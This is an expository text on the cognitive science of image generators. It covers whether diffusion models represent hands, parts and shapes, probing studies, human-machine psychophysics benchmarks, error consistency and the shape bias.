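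A diffusion model might draw a hand with six fingers even if it has learned that hands have five, because it draws all the fingers at once and can't stop after the fifth as a person can. A fair test would look for this knowledge without relying on the drawing, for example by checking whether the model's internal activity distinguishes five fingers from six. If the model improved after training on more hands, that wouldn't show that it already had the knowledge, because the extra training might have supplied it.

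A fair test also needs a realistic idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's (2013) term for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence. If having the concept of a bicycle required being able to draw one that works, nearly half of Lawson's first group would lack it.

### Why a sixth finger is different from a misplaced chain

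A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that hands are a different case. People who draw hands badly make the fingers too short, too stiff or too fat, but adults seldom add a sixth, and one who did would probably notice and erase it. Lawson's study doesn't count against this, because the sketch already included both wheels, so it didn't test whether people would draw the right number. People were vague about how the parts of a bicycle connect, which is harder to remember than how many wheels it has.

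This reply relies more on everyday experience than on experiments, but it is probably right about adults. A shaky hand makes lines crooked but doesn't add fingers, so drawing the wrong number would suggest ignorance or inattention in a person. But the generator turns noise into several fingers at once, so an extra finger may be as ordinary an error for it as a crooked line is for a person. The difference in errors is therefore good evidence that the generator doesn't draw as people do, but weaker evidence about what it represents.

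The point about noticing is harder to answer. Lawson's participants often failed to recognise a wrong bicycle, but in a further experiment 58 people filled in the same sketch with a real bicycle in view, and only 16 per cent made a drawing error. People drawing a hand can look at their own, whereas a diffusion model can compare its picture only with what it learned in training. Its predictions vary more when a hand is going wrong, which is how the detector described in the previous section works, so the model contains some information about the error. But the ordinary drawing process doesn't use this information to remove the extra finger. In a person, knowing that hands have five fingers leads to corrections, and a representation that never does so lacks part of what makes the human concept useful.

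### Drawing well without understanding

If bad drawings don't prove ignorance, good drawings may not prove understanding. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, propose that generative models acquire the ability to produce expert-like work without the understanding that people need in order to produce it. They state the hypothesis as a comparison. Let g be how well someone or something generates answers to a task t, and u how well it understands such answers. Then

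if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) - u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who produces work as good as the model's should understand it considerably better than the model does.

They measured understanding by asking models to pick the right answer from several candidates and by questioning them about finished work. With text, the same model could be tested on both generation and understanding. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse than people at picking the right one. Performance also depended heavily on which wrong answers were included. When choosing a summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right every time if the alternatives were obviously off-topic, but only 19 per cent of the time if they were subtly wrong.

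The evidence about pictures is less direct. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, drew the pictures, and other systems were tested on whether they understood them, including OpenCLIP, a recognition model that scores how well a picture fits a description. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100 per cent with easy alternatives to about 69 per cent with hard ones, while people did well with both. This shows that OpenCLIP misses things in pictures that people see, but the experiment didn't test whether Midjourney understands what it draws.

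West and colleagues also didn't have people draw the pictures. They assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's stylistic quality, which is surely true, but a stylish picture can still have the wrong contents. By their own accuracy measurements, the image generator followed its prompts less reliably than the recognition models picked out matching pictures. The paradox is therefore much better supported for the language models of 2023 than for image generators. It is still a reason not to treat a convincing picture of a hand as proof that the model has the concept, and so a reason to look inside the network.

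### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a picture from the internal activity of a larger network. Suppose the property is how far away each part of a scene is. Researchers run many pictures through the network, record the activity h_1, h_2 and so on at each location, and look up the true depth there. They then find the weights that make this sum as accurate as possible:

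predicted depth = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + ... + b

The network doesn't change. If the sum also predicts depth in new pictures, depth is easy to extract from the activity. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple because a powerful one might work out depth from a description that contains it only implicitly, in Marr and Nishihara's sense.

Even a simple probe has two important limits. The network may contain the information without using it, and the probe may not reveal how the network organises it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) illustrate the second limit in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained a small transformer, a network built around attention layers, to predict the next number in a sequence. Each number encoded the joint output of five hidden processes, but nothing in the data indicated this. A linear probe recovered the state of all five processes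 from the network's activity.

That result fits two very different arrangements. The network might represent every combination of the five processes' states. Each state takes three numbers to describe, so this needs 3^5 - 1 = 242 dimensions, with 1 subtracted because the numbers in a description have a fixed total. Or the network might represent each process separately, which needs only 5 × (3 - 1) = 10 dimensions. To tell these apart, Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activity. They found 11, so the network had learned to treat the five processes as separate parts.

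To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and see what happens to the output. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg did this in 2023 with Stable Diffusion, an early diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the picture. Linear probes could extract the depth of the scene and the division between the main object and its background, even early in the process, when a person could make out very little in the noisy picture. When the researchers altered the activity that carried this information, the finished pictures changed accordingly. The model had learned to represent something about the layout of a scene, and to use it, although it had trained on flat pictures without depth measurements.

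Evidence about parts bears more directly on the question about hands. Also in 2023, Tang and colleagues compared a diffusion model's activity at a chosen point in one photograph with its activity at every point in another. The best match was often the corresponding part, even when the photographs showed different kinds of animal, and nobody had trained the model to match parts. A network that only recorded local colour and texture would have trouble finding these matches, because the ears of two species can look quite different. The model's activity appears to also reflect which part of the animal a point belongs to.

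The order in which a picture changes gives another clue. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart added noise to a picture and let a diffusion model remove it. With a little noise, the model returned roughly the same picture with different details. Past a certain noise level, it suddenly tended to produce a different class of object, although low-level features had changed only gradually and some could survive in the new picture. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, explains this with a simple grammar in which large features consist of smaller ones, as a sentence consists of phrases and words. The theory predicts this sudden transition, and experiments with images and text confirmed it. A model that reuses old low-level features in a new object must be combining features in some way, but those features need not match what people would call parts.

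None of these three lines of work measured the number of parts. Part matching could succeed even on a hand with six fingers. The extra finger looks like a finger and is attached where fingers are, so the model's activity for it should closely match its activity for a finger in another photograph. A diffusion model could therefore represent what a finger is and where fingers belong, as the matching results suggest, without representing how many there should be.

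### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, raise a more general doubt about what can be inferred about a network from good output. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 as parents of the next generation. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning its colour. Every neuron has some level of activity at every pixel, so one can display each neuron's activity as a picture too.

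Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and trained a second network to copy the skull. The second network started from random weights and learned by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth or close an eye, and the picture is still recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

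They call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge, such as the shape shared by both sides of the skull, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models as well, and that better output can hide them.

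The skulls show that perfect output doesn't guarantee an orderly internal structure. They are much weaker evidence about large models, because each of these networks draws a single picture, whereas an image generator has to draw millions. Training a network on only one skull also does little to make it learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues recognise this and suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight. They allow that with enough examples a network might unify what it has learned.

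In 2025, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o's image generator for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb stuck onto it, and all three pictures they show are correct. When they changed "man" to "ape", all three were wrong. Two of the apes had two extra thumbs, and the third held up two hands that each lacked a finger. They infer that the model has no general procedure for adding a thumb, only separate ones for different kinds of hand.

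Six pictures are a small sample, and the distinction between competence and performance applies here too. An illustrator who has drawn thousands of human hands but hardly any ape hands might also get the man right and the ape wrong, despite knowing what an extra thumb is. Kumar and colleagues reply, in effect, that the kind of mistake matters, because the trouble with drawing an ape's hand also affected the number of digits. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the generator reliably drew ordinary ape hands with five digits under the same conditions.

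Later work has made fractured representations look less inevitable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the Picbreeder pictures and changed each weight slightly, one at a time. They scored each network by the share of weights they could change this way with a vision-language model still recognising the object. The score peaked at a particular number of layers, different for each picture, and dropped quickly with more or fewer. It also depended on which connections remained. Removing duplicate neurons produced more symmetrical and orderly features, and in one case cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Networks reduced to the same number of weights by three standard methods of removing connections scored zero. Gradient descent can find fairly orderly solutions, but in these experiments it did so only within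 a narrow range of designs.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. They trained a network to draw a picture while keeping its internal activity easy to compress, as judged by a second network that learned to compress and reconstruct that activity. This favours regular patterns, which compress well. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had internal patterns that followed the butterfly's structure much better than those of an ordinary network with nearly the same output. The method also helped a transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, cutting the number of steps needed to reach the general solution to about a twelfth. Kumar and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the Sheppard paper, had hinted that orderly representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. The new results suggest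 that a suitable addition to ordinary training may be enough.

How a network represents an image internally may matter even when the image is perfect. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares evolved Picbreeder networks with conventionally trained ones and finds that the evolved networks are less likely to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

Shai and colleagues give the most direct reply, and call their results a "reason for representational optimism". Their transformers separated the five hidden processes without any special training method, even though they had ample room not to. However, the researchers built the data from separable processes, and the networks were small. The result also mainly concerns entanglement, and doesn't show whether a model that has learned to add a thumb to a man's hand would reuse the same procedure for an ape's.

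One of their experiments may help explain why image generators draw the wrong number of fingers. They replaced some of the numbers in the sequences at random, so that the best predictions required keeping track of how beliefs about the five processes depended on one another. The networks still began by keeping a separate record of each process, which ignores that dependence, and took it into account only with further training, if at all. A network that kept a separate record of each finger could still draw six, because the right number depends on which other fingers are present. It is unknown whether image generators learn hands this way.

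## How do perceptual experiments compare a model with a person?

Probes and faulty drawings don't settle how much a generator knows about objects. Researchers can also give a model and a person the same task and compare their answers. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study people's concepts, because they can't observe those concepts directly in the brain either.

### Changing one property at a time

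Perceptual experiments mainly use psychophysics, the study of how behaviour changes when an experimenter alters a stimulus in controlled steps. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) applied this method to recognition models. These models are usually tested on thousands of photographs, and the result is a single accuracy figure. If a model fails on a photograph of a chair, the cause might be the lighting, the viewpoint or the clutter around it, and the figure doesn't show which. In a psychophysical experiment, the chair stays the same and only one property varies, such as blur. Plotting accuracy against blur gives a curve that shows how much blur it takes before recognition fails. Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different curves if one gets steadily worse and the other stays accurate up to a point and then fails abruptly.

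People recognise most objects best from certain views, so experiments on people can start with one of those. A model's best view may be different, so RichardWebster and colleagues search for the view to which each model responds most strongly. Any change from that view can only weaken the response or leave it the same.

The observer also has to choose from a fixed list of answers, even when unsure. This forced choice allows a fair comparison between cautious and bold observers, and it means the score for pure guessing is known in advance. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) developed a version with 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and bottle, so guessing gives a score of 6.25 per cent. The recognition models they tested choose among 1,000 narrower labels, including over a hundred breeds of dog. To get an answer from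 the same list of 16, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the labels in each category.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model's errors differ from a person's. In these experiments, people recognised more objects than the networks did under most distortions. As noise increased, people still spread their answers about evenly over the 16 categories, while the network ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

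### The standard human data

In most of those experiments, different people saw different images, so nobody could check whether two people failed on the same ones. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected new data to fix this in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, and their benchmark has become the usual reference. It contains 17 sets of altered images and 85,120 trials from 90 observers. Five of the sets consist of sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve contain degraded photographs, for example with increasing noise or blur.

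After 320 practice trials, observers judged images in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen. Each experiment typically involved four to six people, who each judged many images. Psychologists often prefer this design to an online survey because it gives them control over timing, eyesight and attention. It is less useful for measuring how much people in general differ from one another.

Each image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise (a mask) meant to limit feedback in the brain. A standard recognition network passes an image through its layers once, from first to last, whereas the brain also has many feedback connections from later visual areas to earlier ones. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) describes the theory that a new stimulus interrupts the processing of the old one before feedback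 can alter it. In that experiment the mask came 50 milliseconds after the image, early enough to disrupt feedback signals that take about 40 to 120 milliseconds. A mask after 200 milliseconds limits feedback but can hardly prevent it.

Whether a model outperforms people can depend on how long the people see each image. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 69.8 per cent of the objects after 40 milliseconds, 88.4 per cent after 150 milliseconds, and 98.9 per cent with unlimited time. A model that got 80 per cent right would do better than people given 40 milliseconds, but worse than those given 150 milliseconds or unlimited time. In *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark, 19 people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, so its human scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

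### How an image generator takes the test

An image generator outputs pictures, so it can't directly choose a label in a forced-choice test. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) describes a way to get a label from one without further training, and Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, applied it to the 17 sets of images. A generative model used this way is called a generative classifier, and it recognises an image by finding the label that best explains it.

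Suppose the test image shows a cat and the only labels are "cat" and "dog". The program adds random noise to the image, at a level t between 0 (no noise) and 1 (only noise). The network then predicts the clean image from the noisy one, once with the prompt "A bad photo of a cat" and once with "A bad photo of a dog". The program takes the squared difference between each prediction and the original image. It repeats all this for many samples of noise at different levels and computes, for each label,

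score = average of w_t × (image - predicted image)²

The weight w_t is exp(-7t), so errors at low noise count the most. The label with the smallest score is the answer. Here is an example with three noise levels, in which all the errors are invented:

| Noise level t | Weight | Error with "cat" | Error with "dog" | Weighted, "cat" | Weighted, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 | 11 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
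| 0.3 | 0.12 | 30 | 40 | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 90 | 75 | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| Average | | 43.3 | 42.0 | 3.77 | 4.18 |

The answer is "cat". The procedure makes sense because a smaller weighted error roughly corresponds to a more probable image given the label, and if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the image most probable is also the most probable label.

Without the weights, the answer in this example would be "dog". The weights come from a formula that the researchers chose by hand because it resembled weights they had learned on one set of small photographs. A generative classifier's answers therefore depend on the scoring rule as well as on what the generator has learned. Parti, an autoregressive generator that Jaini and colleagues also tested, avoids this problem because it gives the exact probability of an image for each prompt.

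The reason for showing people the images so briefly also applies less clearly to diffusion models. A diffusion model has to run many times for every label, whereas a recognition network needs only a single pass. But each run starts again from the test image and doesn't build on the previous one, so the process isn't much like feedback in the brain either.

Another limitation is that the squared error covers the whole picture. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with the recognition model OpenCLIP. Changing the background behind an object reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's. The diffusion classifier also did badly when the wrong description differed from the right one only in a small object, because a large object that matched both descriptions dominated the error. In a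 picture of a carrot and an aubergine, with prompts about the colour of the carrot, most of the error fell on the aubergine.

In tests of counting parts, a generator might give the descriptions "a hand with five fingers" and "a hand with six fingers" nearly the same score, even if it represents the difference, because a finger covers so few pixels.

### Do two observers fail on the same images?

Two observers who each get 80 per cent right may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. To tell these cases apart, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers err on the same images than their accuracies would produce by chance.

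Count the images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement is bound to happen even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. For accuracies p_1 and p_2, the expected agreement is

chance = p_1 × p_2 + (1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to these right and wrong answers:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance) / (1 - chance)

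Two independent observers who are each 80 per cent correct would agree on 68 per cent of the images by chance, with both correct on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Out of 100 images, each observer fails on 20, and they share eight of those failures, compared with about four expected by chance. A kappa of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images, 0 that they agreed as often as chance predicts, and a negative value that they shared fewer failures than chance predicts.

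Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, if the remaining answers were independent. In the example, one observer copies a quarter of the answers, so the two agree on those 25 images. They also agree on 68 per cent of the other 75, which is 51 images, for a total of 76.

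A difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. Suppose a person gets 95 per cent of images right and a model gets 60 per cent. Even if the model fails on every image that the person fails on, they agree on only 65 per cent of images. They would agree on 59 per cent by chance, so kappa is at most 0.15. If one observer makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. A low kappa may therefore just mean that the model is much less accurate than people, or much more accurate.

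Kappa also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a bottle, that counts as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore also measures how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. It finds that people's agreement with one another varies markedly with the kind and strength of distortion, so no single human standard applies to all images.

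A high kappa does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues regard shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. In their 2020 experiments, convolutional networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, but the networks' agreement with people on outlines and cue-conflict images was close to chance. This is good evidence that those networks, which are now old, recognised such images differently from people.

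### Images made to set models against each other

On ordinary photographs, most good models give the same answers as people, so the answers don't show which model is more human-like. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) instead uses images made so that two models disagree about them, which means at least one of the models must be wrong about what people see.

To make such an image, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one model confidently recognised, say, a 7 and not a 3, while the other recognised a 3 and not a 7. They scored each image by the smallest of four numbers: the first model's probability for 7, one minus its probability for 3, the second model's probability for 3, and one minus its probability for 7. If the first model gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, and the second gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the score is 0.7, just short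 of the required 0.75. This way, clear-cut probabilities from the first model can't make up for ambiguous ones from the second.

Golan and colleagues showed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. Unlike a forced choice, the ratings let people indicate that an image contained no digit. When neither model had a generative element, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, although both models confidently recognised digits in them. Of the nine models, the one that best predicted people's ratings had a separate generative network for each digit and chose the digit that made the image most probable. A model with ten separate recognition networks did not predict the ratings as well.

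A second experiment tested 60 people on small colour photographs and on "controversial" images, which were designed to make seven models disagree. The best model was a hybrid, trained both to label images and to estimate how probable they are. On the controversial images alone, however, it did not significantly outperform recognition models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to an image.

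People disagree, so no model can predict every person's ratings perfectly. To estimate the limit, Golan and colleagues checked how well the average ratings of the other participants predicted each person's ratings. None of the models in either experiment reached this limit. On the ordinary images alone, recognition models predicted people's ratings better than the two winning models did. The results favour a generative element in models of human recognition, but they don't show that any of these models recognises objects as people do.

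### Images that only the model recognises

Most of these tests check whether a model still performs well after changes that people can ignore, such as a little noise. A converse test checks whether a model misses differences that matter a great deal to people. It uses metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same colour to a person.

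Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for models. They recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage in response to a natural image, such as one of a dog, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. In the networks they studied, each stage depends only on the one before, so the later stages also match and the network labels the new image a dog. If the network discards only information that people also discard when they recognise dogs, people should see a dog too.

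Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise metamers from ten networks. A metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activity at one stage of a network as a natural image does. Participants assigned each image to one of 16 categories, and a mask followed each image. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. For the latest stages, people's accuracy fell almost to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that affect recognition by people and other networks. Changes to training or design made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network the late ones remained much harder than natural images.

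A model could pass this test without being human-like. A program that stored every pixel would pass, because its only metamer would be the original image. The networks were trained to recognise or encode images and sounds rather than generate them, so the result may not hold for image generators.

### What makes a comparison fair

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) lists conditions for drawing conclusions from experiments that compare models with people. Each condition addresses a mistake that researchers have made or could easily make.

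A comparison should isolate the property that is supposed to explain a difference. Three versions of SimCLR, a model trained without labels, coped unusually well with noise and low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) showed that this didn't depend on the lack of labels, because ordinary models trained with labels on the same varied versions of the images did just as well. The generative classifiers of Jaini and colleagues differ from the recognition models in size, design and training data as well as in their objective, so the objective may not explain the difference in results. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) varied only the balance between learning to label images and learning how probable they are. In all six comparisons with people, a mixture of the two came closest. This supports the result of Golan and colleagues, and also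 suggests that a purely generative objective isn't the best.

The conditions should also be equivalent for people and machines. Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs in small steps until most people could no longer recognise them. The last step lowered people's success rate by 0.71 but that of computer models by only 0.14, and they concluded that the models lacked features critical to human recognition. But they had selected the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead used a network to find the smallest crops it could recognise, its success rate fell by 0.99 at the last step, so it was just as sensitive as people, but to different details.

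Evidence that a mechanism helps with a task doesn't show that the task requires it. Small networks had failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, the sort of judgement that the networks in Firestone's example also failed at. A version with an attention mechanism succeeded, and some researchers inferred that such judgements probably need feedback like the brain's. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a larger network without feedback, on 28,000 examples, and it learned the task well.

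A result also needs testing beyond the conditions that produced it. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images with one kind of noise, and the networks became better than people at recognising objects through it. This advantage did not always carry over to other kinds of noise. A network trained on scattered black and white dots did no better than chance on another kind of grainy noise, though the two look much alike to people.

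Researchers tend to assume that a machine solves a problem as they would. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a line closes up into a loop, and it got 99.95 per cent right. A person does this by following the line all the way round, but the task can mostly be done without that. A second network, which could only use patches 33 pixels wide, still got nearly 90 per cent right. The other lines in the images all had long segments, so a loose end on a short segment showed that the shape was open. The first network seems to have used neither method. It did well even on images where this clue was unreliable, but no better than chance when the lines changed colour, which wouldn't trouble a person.

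### How certain is an error-consistency score?

Even a fair comparison can use too few images. For years researchers published kappa values without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by resampling. They drew N images at random, allowing repeats, from an experiment with N images, recalculated kappa, and repeated this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95 per cent of the results shows how much kappa depends on which images happened to be in the experiment.

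In simulations with 400 images and a true kappa of 0.5, the ranges span about 0.2, which is roughly the gap between people and models in the standard benchmark. The benchmark's overall scores are more precise because they average over many experiments. Klein and colleagues reanalysed it and confirmed that people agree with one another more than the 52 models agree with people, but every model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with images hard enough that observers get about 75 per cent right.

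People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which studies how models and people group visual elements, reports an average kappa of 0.489 between pairs of its ten human observers, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Each person's average kappa with the other nine ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. A model that scored 0.35 on the same images would be well below the human average but would still agree with people more than the least typical observer did.

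## Do image generators recognise objects by shape, as people do?

In 1988 the psychologists Landau, Smith and Jones showed two- and three-year-old children a small wooden toy and called it a "dax", a word the children had never heard. The toy was blue, U-shaped and about two inches square, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog*. The children then saw seven other toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched in size and material but not in shape. When the experimenters asked whether each one was a dax, the children said yes to the toys with the same shape.

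Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. It is useful to children because most of the nouns that two-year-olds know name things of similar shape. Cups, for example, may be china or plastic, but nearly all have the same basic shape.

The children were learning a new name from a single example. Tests of computer models are slightly different because they measure whether a model relies on shape to recognise kinds of objects it has already seen thousands of times.

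### A cat with elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and a cat's texture, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the observer used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) by making the cue-conflict images that are now part of the standard benchmark.

They made these images by style transfer, which uses a recognition network to measure a picture's layout and texture. The network's activity at each location describes the layout, and the features that tend to occur together, anywhere in the picture, describe the texture. A program adjusts the pixels of an image until its layout matches one picture, such as a photograph of a cat, and its texture matches another, such as a close-up of elephant skin. The result looks like a cat covered in elephant skin.

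The combined images were made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, in the 16 everyday categories described in the previous section. Four networks had recognised all of these originals correctly, so any difficulty they had with a combined image couldn't come from failing to recognise the original photograph or texture. Of the 1,280 combined images, 1,200 had a shape from one category and a texture from another, and in the other 80 the categories matched. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose a category. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

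The shape bias, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture. All other answers drop out. Someone who names the shape of 900 images, the texture of 100 and something else for 200 has a shape bias of 0.9, or 90 per cent. So does someone who names the shape of nine images, the texture of one and gives nonsense answers to the rest, so the figure means little without some measure of accuracy.

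People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks mostly classified the images by texture, with shape biases of 17.2 per cent for VGG-16, 22.1 for ResNet-50, 31.2 for GoogLeNet and 42.9 for AlexNet. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

These networks can learn to rely on shape when texture doesn't indicate the label. Geirhos and colleagues removed the texture cue by repainting ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs on which such networks train, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. They also tested a network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 10 per cent of repainted ones. Small patches of fur or feathers are evidently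 enough to label most ordinary photographs, so a network can do well on them without learning much about shape.

### Three image generators take the test

An image generator can't rely on patches of fur as easily as an ordinary classifier can, because it has to produce the whole animal. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* had already tested two diffusion models on the cue-conflict images and suggested that removing noise also removes the bias towards texture. Jaini and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti on the full benchmark of 17 sets of altered images, using the method described in the previous section to turn each generator into a classifier. Imagen is a diffusion model from Google that, unlike Stable Diffusion, works directly on pixels, and Parti is autoregressive.

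The table compares their results with those of three recognition models. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and ViT-22B is very large, with 22 billion parameters. The figures for people's accuracy and error consistency come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
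|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Individual people had shape biases from 92 to 99 per cent, so all three generators were within the human range. No earlier model had reached that range. The generators were smaller than ViT-22B, were trained on less data, and were not designed to label images.

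The size of the generators' lead over CLIP depends on how many prompt wordings CLIP uses. CLIP usually averages over 80 wordings, which gave it a shape bias of 57 per cent, 35 to 42 points below the generators. The generators used a single prompt. When CLIP did too, its shape bias was 80 per cent and the gap was only 12 to 19 points.

The generators were less impressive on the other two measures. Parti was about as accurate as ResNet-50, a much older and simpler model. Imagen had the highest error consistency of any model at the time, but its errors still matched people's far less than people's errors matched each other's. The other two generators did no better than CLIP. Imagen's lead over CLIP was only 0.03, which may not mean much, because the scores of similar models overlapped so much when Klein and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark. On the cue-conflict images alone, however, the generators'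 errors were more like people's than like those of recognition models.

All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also struggled to draw them, for example when asked for an upside-down dog. A generative classifier recognises a dog by trying to reconstruct it, so if it can't draw an upside-down dog, we should expect it to have trouble recognising one. The two failures are therefore not independent evidence that the models had never learned what a dog looks like upside down. The generators' trouble with rotated objects does count against the idea that they had something like Marr and Nishihara's description, with coordinates fixed to the object, because such a description wouldn't change when the dog turned over. They seem to have had something more like a store of mostly upright views.

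Jaini and colleagues also tried pictures that people can see in more than one way, including the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. They had the generators reconstruct it once with a prompt for a duck and once with a prompt for a rabbit. The duck faced left and the rabbit faced right, as people see them. In a picture of a rock in which people see a face, the reconstructed face had the right position and pose. (Parti can't edit pictures, so another Google generator, Muse, took its place.)

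Four pictures are too few to support their conclusion that the generators understand such illusions. The prompt also specified what each generator should find, whereas people usually see a duck or a rabbit without being told what to look for. The results do show that a generator can fit a beak and a pair of ears to the same lines, which requires some information about where the parts of each animal go. Prompting the generators to find animals that people can't see in the drawing would help to show how much of this comes from the drawing and how much from the prompt.

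### Does the shape bias come from ignoring fine detail?

Fur and elephant skin are mostly fine detail, while a cat's outline is still visible after a good deal of blurring. A model that didn't use fine detail would therefore tend to classify images by shape, even if it had no better concept of a cat. Jaini and colleagues suspected something like this because the diffusion models' reconstructions usually had little texture left. Across 60 models, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a stronger shape bias, with a correlation of 0.59.

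To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-50 on photographs mixed with random noise, as in diffusion training. The network still learned only to label pictures, not to produce them. When they also added noise to the test images, its shape bias was 78 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the standard version. But it became less like a person on two other measures, as its accuracy on the altered images fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

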